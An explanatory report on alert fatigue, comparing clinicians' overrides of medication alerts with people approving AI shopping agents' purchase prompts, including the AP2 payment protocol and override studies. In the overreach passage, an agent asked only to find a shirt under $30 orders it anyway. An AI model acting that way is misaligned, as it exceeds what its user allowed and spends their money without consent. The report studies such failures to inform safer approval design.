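# Medication alert fatigue and the design of purchase approval prompts for AI agents

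## How medication alerts and agent purchase prompts work

When clinicians in hospitals and clinics order drugs by computer, the software checks each new prescription against a set of risk rules and shows a warning, called a medication alert, if the order matches one. For example, the new drug may interact with another that the patient takes, or the dose may be unusually high. Many of these alerts concern risks that the clinician already knows about or that hardly apply to the patient. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that follows exposure to many warnings, especially irrelevant ones. Clinicians override most of the medication alerts they see, meaning they continue with the order anyway.

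AI agents that shop for people seem to raise a similar design problem. These agents, which are built on language models, can search shops, fill a cart and pay. Before paying, an agent may show a purchase approval prompt, a request to confirm that specific purchase. Someone who gets these requests all day may start to approve them without reading them, which is called approval fatigue. There are signs of it in other agent work. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts.

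### A drug order, from entry to override

In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old man takes warfarin, a blood thinner, because an irregular heartbeat puts him at risk of a stroke. He has a urinary infection, and his doctor wants to prescribe trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. The two drugs have a well-known drug-drug interaction, meaning that taking one changes the effect or safety of the other. Sulfamethoxazole slows CYP2C9, a liver enzyme that clears the more potent form of warfarin from the blood, so warfarin builds up over the next few days and the blood clots more slowly. Doctors monitor clotting with a blood test called the INR, which should be between 2 and 3 for most patients on warfarin. If it rises far above that, the man could bleed into the gut or the brain. An injury caused by a medicine is called an adverse drug event.

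The doctor opens the man's record, selects the antibiotic, and enters the dose, route, frequency and duration. The software converts the drug to a code for its ingredients, because the rules are based on ingredients rather than brand names. It then checks the patient's active medicines, allergies, recent laboratory results, age and weight for anything that a rule links to the new order. Hospitals commonly buy these rules from a drug-information company as a large table of drug pairs, each with a severity grade and a short explanation. The hospital decides which grades its clinicians will see. The table lists warfarin with sulfamethoxazole as a high-severity pair, so the order matches a rule.

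When a doctor orders an antibiotic that interacts with a patient's warfarin, a window opens over the order. It shows both drugs, the severity of the interaction and the bleeding risk, and usually suggests a response, such as closer INR checks or a different antibiotic. The doctor can cancel the antibiotic, replace it, stop the warfarin, or override the alert by continuing with the order. Many systems then ask for a reason, which the doctor types in or picks from a short menu with options such as "will monitor", "patient has taken this before" or "benefit outweighs risk". The software stores the alert, the doctor's name, the time, the choice and the reason. The order then goes to a pharmacist, who may get the same warning.

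The rule matched only two ingredients. The doctor may already have cut the warfarin dose and booked an INR test in three days, in which case overriding the alert could be sound treatment. Reviewers who read the chart later would count it as an appropriate override, meaning it was clinically justified for that patient. Or the doctor may have clicked "will monitor" and booked nothing. The system records the same reason in both cases, so the reason is weak evidence about the quality of the decision.

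Interactions are only one thing the rules look for. With the right patient, the same antibiotic could set off every main type of alert:

| Alert type | What the software compares with the order | What would set it off here |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Other active medicines | The patient takes warfarin |
| Allergy | Recorded allergies | The record lists a reaction to a sulfonamide antibiotic |
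| Duplicate | Active orders for the same drug or drug class | Another doctor ordered the same antibiotic yesterday |
| Dose | The usual range for one dose or one day | The order is for several times the usual number of tablets |
| Kidney function | The estimated rate at which the kidneys clear drugs | The rate is low enough that the label calls for half the usual dose |
| Age | Age limits for the drug | The patient is an infant under two months old |

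Medication alerts rely on data that varies widely in quality. A duplicate-order alert needs only an accurate list of current orders. An allergy alert depends on the allergies entered in the patient's record, and an entry may describe an upset stomach rather than a true allergy. A kidney function alert can be wrong because the last blood test is old.

Hospitals also choose how much an alert interrupts the doctor. The window in the example is an interruptive alert, which stops the doctor's work until they respond. The hospital could instead put the same text in a side panel as a passive notice, which needs no response. It could also use a hard stop, which the doctor cannot dismiss alone. The order then stays blocked or waits for someone else's permission. Tiering means sorting the warnings by severity and giving each level a different form of interruption.

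### An agent purchase, from instruction to payment

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, divide an agent payment into intent, authorization, payment and fulfillment. Suppose someone asks an agent for size 9 running shoes under $150. The agent searches, compares what the shops offer and chooses a pair. In doing so, it also makes choices the person never specified, such as the colour, seller, delivery time and return terms. It then puts the shoes in a cart and goes to checkout, where the shop calculates the total with tax and shipping. Until then, there is no definite purchase to approve. Approval releases a payment credential, the shop charges it, and the shoes ship.

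Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a public set of rules for these last steps. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Google published version 0.2 alongside the donation. Its main addition, which the FIDO Alliance highlights, is support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. Version 0.2 was still current in August 2026.

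The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles: the shopping agent, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, a credential provider that holds the user's card or other means of payment, and a "trusted surface". The agent drafts the request, and the trusted surface is a separate screen that shows the user what they are agreeing to and collects their consent. The trusted surface must run on deterministic code with no language model, because the specification treats a shopping agent as a potential attacker.

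### Approving a cart and approving limits

The protocol has two modes, which require different things from the person. In Human Present mode, the person approves a finished cart. The shop digitally signs the checkout, which fixes the items and the price. The agent chooses a payment method and drafts two "mandates", one stating for the shop what the person is buying and one stating for the payment companies how much to pay and from which account. The trusted surface displays both, and the person consents, for instance with a fingerprint. Both mandates include a hash of the shop's checkout, a short code computed from its contents, so a cart that changed afterwards would no longer match. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token for the purchase. The shop compares the other mandate with the current cart and takes the payment. According to AP2, an ordinary online checkout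 could often do the same job, since the person sees the final cart anyway.

In a Human Not Present purchase, the person approves a set of limits instead of a finished cart. This is a standing authorization, which lets the agent buy within those limits without asking each time. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives two examples: buying shoes once the price drops below $100, and buying two concert tickets near the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they become available. The agent states its understanding of the task, and the person confirms it, authenticates and leaves. When the agent later finds a match, it signs the cart with its own key and presents that signature together with the person's earlier permission. The shop and the payment companies then check the purchase against the limits.

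Limits on the shop's side can specify the permitted merchants, products and quantities. Limits on the payment side can specify an amount range, the payees, the payment methods, the dates, a total budget and a frequency, such as monthly for at most 12 payments. The checks apply these limits quite literally. In one example from the documentation, the limits require one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A cart with both the red and the blue shoes fails, and so does a cart without the socks. In another example, the permission covers one gold sneaker from one shop and expires after an hour. The agent signs a matching $199 cart 19 seconds after the permission begins.

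A standing authorization can be nearly as specific as a cart or much less specific. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, and the rules for repeat payments apply only if the person has agreed to them. But a monthly budget spread over several payees could run for a year without the agent asking the person again.

The limits also cover only what their terms can express. A price ceiling is easy to check, but the documentation defines no limit for nearness to the stage. The agent would have to turn that preference into a list of acceptable tickets before the person signs, unless somebody defines a new type of limit, which the protocol permits. If a merchant cannot tell whether a cart satisfies the limits, it can return an error that brings the person back to approve the finished cart in an ordinary prompt, despite the standing authorization.

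It is less certain how well such limits hold in practice. Jiang and colleagues modelled AP2 and three other payment protocols in Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, and reported a total of 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies across the four protocols. They also describe a general weakness, relevant to any permission given in advance, in which each step can be valid by itself while the whole transaction departs from what the user authorized.

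A looser permission leaves more room for overreach, an agent action that goes beyond what the person asked for or would have allowed. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a person who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway. The shop receives a valid access token, which the person may have approved weeks earlier, but the instruction not to buy never leaves the agent's provider. General access to a shopping account therefore differs from a standing authorization with limits that a shop can check. AP2 can supply a record of the approved limits in a dispute, as Luitel notes, but it does not decide who bears the loss.

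### How shopping agents asked for confirmation in 2026

Google's own shopping features have mostly asked people to approve a specific purchase. Google began rolling out its agentic checkout in November 2025 and promised in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* to ask permission every time and to buy only after the user had confirmed the purchase and shipping details. Google described the steps on a help page in March 2026. The shopper sets a target price, and when the price falls that far, a notification leads to a review page with the product, merchant, address, payment method and the original, current and target prices. The agent buys after the shopper taps "Buy for me with GPay". In AP2's shoe example, reaching the target price triggers the purchase itself rather than a request for approval.

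As of the June 2026 version of the help page, Google would complete a purchase only at or below the total the shopper had confirmed. If the price had risen since then, Google would charge nothing. A shopper who gets the wrong item has to resolve the problem with the merchant.

Over the rest of the year, Google added more ways to pay. In July, Sood (2026) reported in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* that Google's agent Spark could work through a user's signed-in browser accounts but still needed approval for sensitive actions. In October, Ganapathy (2026) announced the US launch of Universal Cart, which collects items from several retailers, in *An intelligent new shopping cart*. Shoppers can check out in the cart or on the store's own site (Southern, 2026, *Google's Universal Cart Is Live*). In November, Gemini's task mode gained card payments in the US through Visa and Mastercard tokens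 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*).

Perplexity, an AI search service, offers purchases through PayPal. According to an undated PayPal guide, the shopper chooses a product, presses a buy button, and then logs in or confirms with saved credentials or a passkey, which also serves as proof of identity.

Anthropic took the opposite course with its browser agent. As of late August 2026, its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibited Claude from making purchases or financial transactions, even with the user's approval. The ban applied in all three modes the guide described: the user approves each action, an automated check reviews each action, or actions run unchecked.

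In an update of 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the automated check by making "auto mode" the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, safe actions go ahead and risky ones are blocked while Claude looks for another route. The update does not mention purchases. In Claude Code, Anthropic aims the check at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, which could arguably include a purchase. But in Chrome, automatic approval already coexisted with a ban on buying in August, so the October change probably affected who reviews the actions Claude was already allowed to take and did not permit purchases. Neither document settles whether this is also true of Claude apps outside the browser.

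### What an interruption has to earn

The designer of a drug alert or purchase prompt must decide in advance which orders need a second look. The designer can check that decision by measuring positive predictive value, the share of warnings that point to a real problem. If a rule fires 200 times and 10 of those orders would have put the patient at real risk, its positive predictive value is 5%. The designer can also run a seeded test, which places a known bad item among ordinary prompts to measure how often people catch it.

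Neither figure measures how serious the prevented harm is. A rule with a value of 5% may justify its 190 needless windows if the other 10 prevent a bleed in the brain, but may not if they prevent a mild rash. A prompt that catches a $2,000 order for the wrong laptop is more useful than one that catches an order for socks in the wrong colour. Every needless window also leaves people with less attention for the next one.

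## How often clinicians override medication alerts, and how often they are right

Clinicians override an estimated 79.8% of the drug interaction alerts they see (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). This pooled rate comes from *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) that reviews 44 studies. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

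Earlier reviews reported different override rates. Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues reviewed 34 studies in *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022) and reported rates from 55% to 98% without averaging them. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis of 16 articles, found an average of 90%, with an interval of 85% to 95%.

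### Why the estimates differ

The two averages come from different sets of studies, and results vary between studies far more than chance would explain. The 2024 meta-analysis reports an I² of 100%, meaning that virtually all of the variation between studies is estimated to reflect real differences rather than chance. I² is this high partly because studies in this field can be very large. One in Villa Zapata's table covers 3.1 million alerts at ten US sites, and chance hardly affects a rate based on so many. But the high I² also means that the 90% is an average over very different hospitals. The 85% to 95% interval describes the uncertainty in that average, and another hospital's own rate could easily lie outside it.

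Villa Zapata and colleagues suggest several reasons why override rates vary between studies. Hospitals display alerts differently and choose different interactions to warn about. Half of the studies collected data for less than a year, and the shortest ran for four days. Researchers also define an override differently, which can change the rate even when the alerts are the same. The review's table includes two outpatient studies from Massachusetts that each cover 36 months and 24,849 alerts. Their override rates are 60% and 55%, so the two teams apparently counted the same alerts in different ways.

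A single decision can set off several alerts, which inflates the alert count. At the hospital studied in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, doctors needed a password from a pharmacist to order a contraindicated pair of drugs. Some doctors clicked "cancel" to dismiss the alert, found that it had cancelled the order, and set off another alert when they entered the order again. The system logged 1,449 alerts in a year. The number fell to 531 when the researchers counted same-day repeats once, and to 170 when they also merged repeats from a patient's later visits. Villa Zapata's table lists the hospital's override rate as 65%, calculated from the 170 alerts.

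Order logs can miss many overrides, as two studies of the emergency department at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul show. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that doctors there overrode 63.8% of 102,887 alerts, based on 18 months of logs. For *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022), Park, Chae and colleagues read the patient records behind 382 alerts from the same department. According to the log, doctors had overridden 200 of them, or 52%. But many doctors had deleted an order after an alert and then prescribed the same thing again. When Park and colleagues counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override, the total rose to 355, or 92.9%. At least 155 of the 182 alerts that had seemed to work were thus followed by the same prescription.

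Park and colleagues sampled only from 20 alerts that doctors overrode frequently, so the 92.9% is not an estimate for the whole department. The change from 52% to 92.9% within one sample suggests that studies based on logs alone may understate how often clinicians go ahead despite an alert.

When clinicians don't override an alert, they often abandon the order instead of replacing it. *Universal Patient Identifier and Interoperability for Detection of Serious Drug Interactions* reports that, of 242,646 alerts for serious interactions, 73.5% ended in an override, 16.5% in an abandoned order, and only 10.0% in a replacement.

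### Which alerts clinicians are right to override

An override rate also doesn't measure whether clinicians were right to override. Nanji and colleagues studied both the rate and the appropriateness of overrides among inpatients at a 793-bed teaching hospital over three years. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate alerts, and reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary of the study on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, reports nearly 340,000 overrides. If the reviewers' judgments are representative of all of these, about 40%, or around 136,000, had no good clinical reason.

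The share of overrides that the reviewers accepted averaged 60% but varied widely by alert type. They accepted 98% of overrides for duplicate alerts, 96.5% for allergy alerts, and 82.5% for formulary alerts, which suggest a substitute from the hospital's preferred list of drugs. They accepted only 26.4% when the alert recommended a different drug because of the patient's age, and 2.2% when the reason was poor kidney function. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), reports a figure of 62% for interaction alerts.

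The reasons clinicians give help explain the contrast. A duplicate alert can appear when a patient is switching drugs or needs two strengths of the same drug. An allergy alert can appear for a patient who has taken the drug before without a reaction. In both cases, the rule has matched something in the record that poses no danger. A kidney alert uses the patient's own test results, so it is presumably harder to dismiss as irrelevant.

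In the same hospital, clinicians overrode 81.9% of allergy alerts and 51.9% of duplicate alerts, and were nearly always right to do so. They overrode 68.2% of interaction alerts, and were wrong more than a third of the time. A manager who saw only the override rates would probably worry most about allergy alerts, even though overrides of interaction alerts were more often wrong.

AHRQ PSNet warns that the hospital used an older, homegrown ordering system, so the results may not carry over to common commercial ones. The ranking of alert types also varies between studies. One intensive care study in Poly's review judged 87.5% of overrides of kidney alerts appropriate. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues reviewed overrides at two Riyadh hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022). They judged 62.2% of overrides appropriate for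 one kind of allergy alert and 43.2% for another, the lowest figures for any alert type they reviewed.

### How reviewers judge an override

Reviewers usually begin by writing criteria for when it is appropriate to override each type of alert, based on guidelines, earlier studies and their own clinical experience. Pharmacists, doctors or nurses then read the patient's chart, decide whether the override met the criteria, and settle disagreements by discussion. They may accept "will monitor" as a reason if monitoring would protect the patient, but a strict reviewer also checks whether anyone ordered the test.

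*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined drug interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices in the Boston area from 2009 to 2011. The practices had already removed many unhelpful alerts and sorted the rest into three levels by severity. If an interaction was life-threatening, the clinician had to stop one of the drugs, and if it was minor, the system showed a passive notice. The study focused on the middle level, where clinicians could override an alert after choosing a reason. They overrode 60.2% of these alerts.

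The researchers picked the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and drew eight overrides at random from each, 496 in all. In the first stage, a panel screened the drug pairs and rejected an override if the combination raised the risk of certain serious effects, such as serotonin syndrome (a dangerous excess of the brain chemical serotonin) or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The panel judged 338 overrides (68.2%) appropriate. Because the sample came from the heaviest overriders, the share of appropriate overrides among all clinicians at the practices could differ.

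In the second stage, a pharmacist read the charts for those 338 overrides to check whether the clinicians had done what they said they would. Of the 121 who had promised to monitor the patient, only 43 (35.5%) had ordered the test in time, compared with 21 of the 35 (60%) who had promised to adjust the dose and did. Overall, clinicians had taken the intended action in 214 of the 338 cases. In the full sample, 68% of overrides were sound if a defensible drug pair is enough, but only 43% were if the clinician also has to follow through.

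The sample included 14 overrides for warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole or a related antibiotic, the interaction in the earlier example. The panel rejected only one override in the whole sample because of bleeding, so nearly all of the 14 presumably passed the first stage. A doctor who clicked "will monitor" and booked nothing could have passed that stage and failed only when the pharmacist looked for the INR test. The time limit for that test was three weeks, which seems generous for an interaction that develops over days.

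The share of overrides judged appropriate can depend more on the reviewers' criteria than on the clinicians' behaviour. Poly's review includes another study by Nanji and colleagues, of outpatients, which covered the same three years as Slight's study and shared several of its researchers. Both studies found that clinicians overrode 60.2% of interaction alerts, and the two teams probably drew on many of the same alerts. But Nanji's reviewers judged only 12% of the interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 68.2% in Slight's study.

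Reviewers within a single study usually agree with one another. Poly and colleagues report kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. These values show that the reviewers applied their criteria consistently, but another team could apply different criteria just as consistently. Agreement was much weaker in Park and colleagues' study in Seoul, where kappa for judging the doctors' responses was only 0.28. The alerts there were passive notices, so the reviewers had no override reasons to work from.

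Alsaidan and colleagues assessed the alert and the override separately in a sample of 307 overrides. They judged that the system had followed its own rules in showing the alert in 80.1% of cases, and that the clinician was right to override it for that patient in 79.5%. The software can therefore work as designed and still interrupt clinicians who are making sound decisions.

The sample contained similar numbers of most alert types, although duplicates made up almost 80% of the 4.4 million alerts at the two hospitals. Weighting each type by its real number of overrides would raise the share of overrides judged appropriate to about 87%. The recorded reasons would have been a poor substitute for chart review, because clinicians gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides and two-thirds of the reasons they typed themselves were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

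These many choices may help explain why O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Clinicians will look careful if the sample is full of duplicate alerts, but may look reckless if it consists of kidney alerts. Small samples can produce the most extreme results. In Poly's review, the lowest share of appropriate overrides for interaction alerts, 0%, comes from a study that examined just 15 such overrides, all cases in which the clinician had called the warning inaccurate.

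### Why the same override rate can hide different risks

Consider two imaginary hospitals that each show 1,000 alerts, of which 100 point to a real problem. Clinicians at both override 900.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alerts that point to a real problem | 100 | 100 |
| Total overrides | 900 | 900 |
| Overrides of needless alerts | 895 | 820 |
| Overrides of real problems | 5 | 80 |
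| Appropriate share of overrides | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| Real problems that clinicians act on | 95 | 20 |

Both hospitals have an override rate of 90% and a positive predictive value of 10%, but clinicians at Hospital A act on nearly every real problem, while those at Hospital B miss four out of five. The share of overrides that were appropriate barely reflects this difference. Hospital B's 91.1% looks reassuring because needless alerts far outnumber real ones. To compare the two hospitals for safety, a reviewer would have to count how many of the 100 real problems clinicians missed at each.

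The Seoul department looks more like Hospital B than its headline figures suggest. Park and colleagues judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, including 340 of the 355 overrides. However, only 28 of the 382 alerts were clinically relevant, and the doctors overrode 15 of those, more than half. These figures cannot give a precise miss rate for the department, because 28 is a small count, the reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant (a kappa of 0.47), and the sample included no interaction alerts. They do show that doctors can respond appropriately to most alerts and still miss many of the important ones.

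### MedGuard and a low override rate

In *Clinical Usefulness of Drug-Disease Interaction Alerts from a Clinical Decision Support System*, Poly, Islam and Li studied outpatient alerts from January 2021 at a university teaching hospital in Taipei. The hospital's alert system, MedGuard, compared drugs with the patient's recorded diagnoses. It showed alerts on 2.67% of about 52,600 prescriptions, 1,409 alerts in total, and doctors overrode 38.7% of them. In Riyadh, by comparison, there were 87 alerts for every 100 drug orders, and clinicians overrode 95.2%.

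MedGuard rarely interrupted doctors, and they dismissed fewer than half of its alerts, but it is much less clear that it made prescribing safer. The hospital's doctors accepted 643 alerts but changed the drug after only 72, about 5% of all the alerts shown. The study does not explain what acceptance meant for the other 571. In its breakdown, about 220 more alerts got no response at all. If success means a different prescription, MedGuard was far less effective than its low override rate suggests.

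The reviewers also judged that 2.2% of the 500 overrides they examined were appropriate. Taken at face value, this means that doctors were almost always wrong to dismiss those alerts. If the same rate held for all 545 overrides, doctors would have wrongly dismissed about 38% of MedGuard's alerts. Doctors in the Seoul sample overrode far more, but they wrongly overrode only 3.9% of alerts.

But the 2.2% may reflect the reviewers' criteria more than the doctors' judgment. The reviewers compared each order with a medical reference and standard guidelines. The published examples include an alert about alprazolam, a sedative, for a patient whose recorded diagnoses were pneumonia and asthma, and one about atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, for a man with an enlarged prostate. Alerts like these could mean that the prescription was dangerous, or only that nobody had recorded the diagnosis it was meant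 to treat. In the second case, overriding the alert might be harmless even if the drug matches none of the patient's recorded diagnoses.

The results also call for caution because the two pharmacists who wrote the criteria and reviewed the overrides were among the study's three authors. All three list an affiliation with AESOP, the company whose website the paper gives for MedGuard. The study covered one month at one hospital, with no comparison system and no record of injuries. It included only drug-disease alerts, so its 38.7% is not directly comparable with O'Sullivan's 79.8% for interactions.

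### What a high approval rate means for purchases

The same uncertainty applies to people who approve an AI agent's requests. Suppose a shopping agent submits 1,000 carts for approval, and 30 contain a mistake, such as the wrong size or a seller who does not accept returns. A shopper who reads every prompt and catches every mistake approves 970 carts, but so does one who rejects 3% at random without reading and lets about 29 of the mistakes through. The high approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code could come from either kind of user.

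High approval rates are even less surprising for purchases than for drug orders. A medication alert appears because a rule detects a possible problem, while a purchase approval prompt may appear for every cart, including the many that are what the person wanted. If an agent got better at shopping, the approval rate would rise even if people read the prompts as carefully as before.

To judge whether approvals were sound, a company would have to check a sample of approved carts against the original instructions, much as Slight and colleagues checked overrides against patient charts. It would first need criteria for a sound approval. If someone asked for running shoes under $150 and the agent chose a $149 pair that takes three weeks to arrive, one reviewer might call the approval sound and another might call it a mistake. The company would also have to check rejected carts, because a shopper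 may turn down a pair of shoes in the prompt and buy the same pair on the shop's own site an hour later, like the doctors in Seoul who deleted an order and then entered it again.

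## Why warnings stop being read

A high override rate does not show whether clinicians read the alerts before dismissing them. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of surveyed physicians said they dismissed alerts without reading them and 81% felt overwhelmed by the number of alerts, although 76% found alerts helpful. Researchers usually blame unread alerts on irrelevance, overload or habituation, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

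Clinicians may stop reading alerts because they learn to expect irrelevant ones that point to no real problem, as most do. If so, they should respond more to the types of alert that are usually right, and removing false alarms should make them pay more attention to the rest.

Overload means that a clinician receives more alerts than they can process in the time available. Someone with ten minutes for a patient may be unable to deal with five alerts, even if all five are relevant. The response rate should fall as alerts accumulate within a visit and recover in a visit with fewer alerts.

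Habituation means that repetition has made the response to an alert automatic. The alert should then get the most attention when it is new and less each month afterwards, even if it is just as relevant. Changing its appearance should restore some of that attention.

These explanations can be true together. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians later miss true alerts too. A hospital that shows more alerts probably also shows more false ones, which makes it hard to separate the effects of overload and irrelevance using ordinary hospital records.

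### How a good rule produces mostly false alarms

Suppose doctors enter 1,000 drug orders, of which 10 are hazardous. An alert rule flags 9 of the 10, but also 198 (20%) of the 990 safe orders. The doctors see 207 alerts, of which 9 are true, so the positive predictive value is about 4%.

The general formula uses the share of orders that are hazardous (p), the share of hazardous orders that the rule catches (s), and the share of safe orders that set it off (f):

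Positive predictive value = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

In the example, this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.198). The result is low because safe orders outnumber hazardous ones by 99 to 1, so even a modest error rate on safe orders produces far more alerts than the hazards do. Catching the tenth hazard as well would raise the value only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Reducing the false alarms makes much more difference:

| Share of safe orders that set off the rule | False alarms (rounded) | True alerts | Positive predictive value |
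|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 198 | 9 | 4% |
| 10% | 99 | 9 | 8% |
| 5% | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| 2% | 20 | 9 | 31% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

Even a rule that fires on only 1% of safe orders is wrong slightly more often than it is right.

The original rule is still informative, since one in 23 orders with an alert is hazardous, compared with one in 793 without. But a doctor who sees two alerts a day would see a correct one only about every 12 working days, and a doctor who overrode every alert unread would be right 96% of the time. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) suggests that clinicians may be "probability matching", which means acting on a signal about as often as the signal is correct. Because about 4% of these alerts are correct, clinicians would act on about 8 of the 207. If they picked those 8 without reading, they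 would usually miss all nine hazardous orders.

If a purchase approval prompt appears for every cart, its positive predictive value is the share of carts that contain a mistake, which is 3% in the earlier example. That share falls as the agent improves, so people have less reason to read the prompt.

### The number of alerts and the share of repeats

Ancker and colleagues used the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City to test for overload and habituation. From January 2010 to June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million clinical reminders, such as prompts to give a vaccine or order a diabetes test, and 326,000 alerts for drug interactions and allergies.

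The records contained no direct measure of overload, so the researchers used substitutes. They measured the amount of work by patients and visits per year, and its complexity by alerts per visit and the patients' other illnesses. To measure uninformative alerts, they counted repeats, meaning alerts that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. For a typical clinician, about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

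Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower, in relative terms, for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. Clinicians who got more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8% of them, while the others accepted 26.7%. Clinicians with more patients or visits were no less likely to accept reminders.

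This is weaker evidence for overload than it may seem, because the study compared clinicians with different averages rather than one clinician's busy and quiet visits. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which is the opposite of what we would expect from overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor, such as having many patients who take several drugs, explains this result. If so, such a factor could presumably distort the other results too.

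The study provides little evidence about drug alerts themselves. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate had almost no room to fall. The number of drug alerts per visit had no clear effect, and the effect of repeated alerts was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, although both groups used the same system. The researchers suggest this may be because nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology.

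Clinicians overrode repeats of a drug alert for the same patient 99.9% of the time if they had overridden the first one, and 58.4% of the time if they had accepted it. A clinician who has already weighed the risk for a patient and decided to go ahead has little reason to decide differently when the same alert appears at the next refill. In that case the repeat is irrelevant, and the clinician may be overriding it while paying attention rather than out of habit.

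Ancker and colleagues also cite a chart review in which experts judged whether overrides of warfarin interaction alerts were appropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. This is more direct evidence of overload than a count of overrides, because the review separated inappropriate overrides from sound ones.

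### Responses to the same alert over time

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, found that physicians responded to alerts less often over time, as would be expected from habituation. They randomized 178 physicians to receive alerts for recruiting patients to an ongoing clinical trial, and recorded the responses for 36 weeks. The response rate fell by 2.7% with each time period but was still between 30% and 40% at the end.

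Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* reports that the response rate to clinical trial alerts, measured in two-week periods, fell from about 50% to 35%. Ancker and colleagues describe the same decline as 2.7% a week, but that would have left the rate at about 19%. A 2.7% fall every two weeks fits the reported figures much better.

The share of alerts that led to a referral fell further, from about 33% to 9%. Physicians kept answering the alert after they had largely stopped acting on it. Habituation is one possible reason, but as the months passed, physicians may also have already considered many of their suitable patients, or learned that few of them wanted to join. The decline was measured in the same physicians over time, so the randomization does not rule out these other explanations.

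Ancker and colleagues looked for a similar decline in six newly introduced reminders and found an early peak followed by a fall in only one. That reminder was for the flu vaccine, and late in the season more patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and the typical clinician in the study received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so clinicians may already have been accustomed to reminders before these six appeared.

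Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of accumulated exposure in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*. They tracked one passive notice at UCLA Health, a Los Angeles health system, across 418 physicians and 55,649 visits over 41 months. The notice appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested at least mild depression. For each visit, they counted the other alerts on screen and all the alerts the physician had seen in the previous 90 days, excluding medication alerts.

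| Alerts seen in the previous 90 days | Adjusted chance of responding to the depression notice |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39% |
| 125 to 333 | 42% |
| 334 to 720 | 32% |
| More than 720 | 20% |

Other alerts in the same visit mattered less. Physicians responded 35% of the time when there were no others and 30% when there were three or more. The timing also suggests that overload within a visit was not the main cause. The average number of competing alerts doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 per visit in June 2019, but responses declined gradually over the following months. If physicians had been running out of time, responses should have dropped at once.

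The estimates changed little when Murad and colleagues used a model that removes fixed differences between physicians, so the pattern is probably not just due to less attentive physicians getting more alerts. But the model did not adjust for the date, so other changes during those months could have contributed. The study also can't separate habituation from learned distrust, because the 90-day count includes both useful and useless alerts.

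### How long alerts stay open

*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) measured alert dwell time, the time between an alert's appearance and its dismissal, for 1.2 million interruptive alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds. In that time they could recognise a familiar window, but could hardly read an unfamiliar warning and check it against the patient's record.

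During the study, Duke introduced an alert for uncontrolled blood pressure. Clinicians kept it open for a median of 10 seconds in the first two months and 6 seconds from the third month on. An earlier study of a children's hospital found a similar difference, with a median of 11 seconds for alerts that appeared only once and 7 seconds for frequent alerts.

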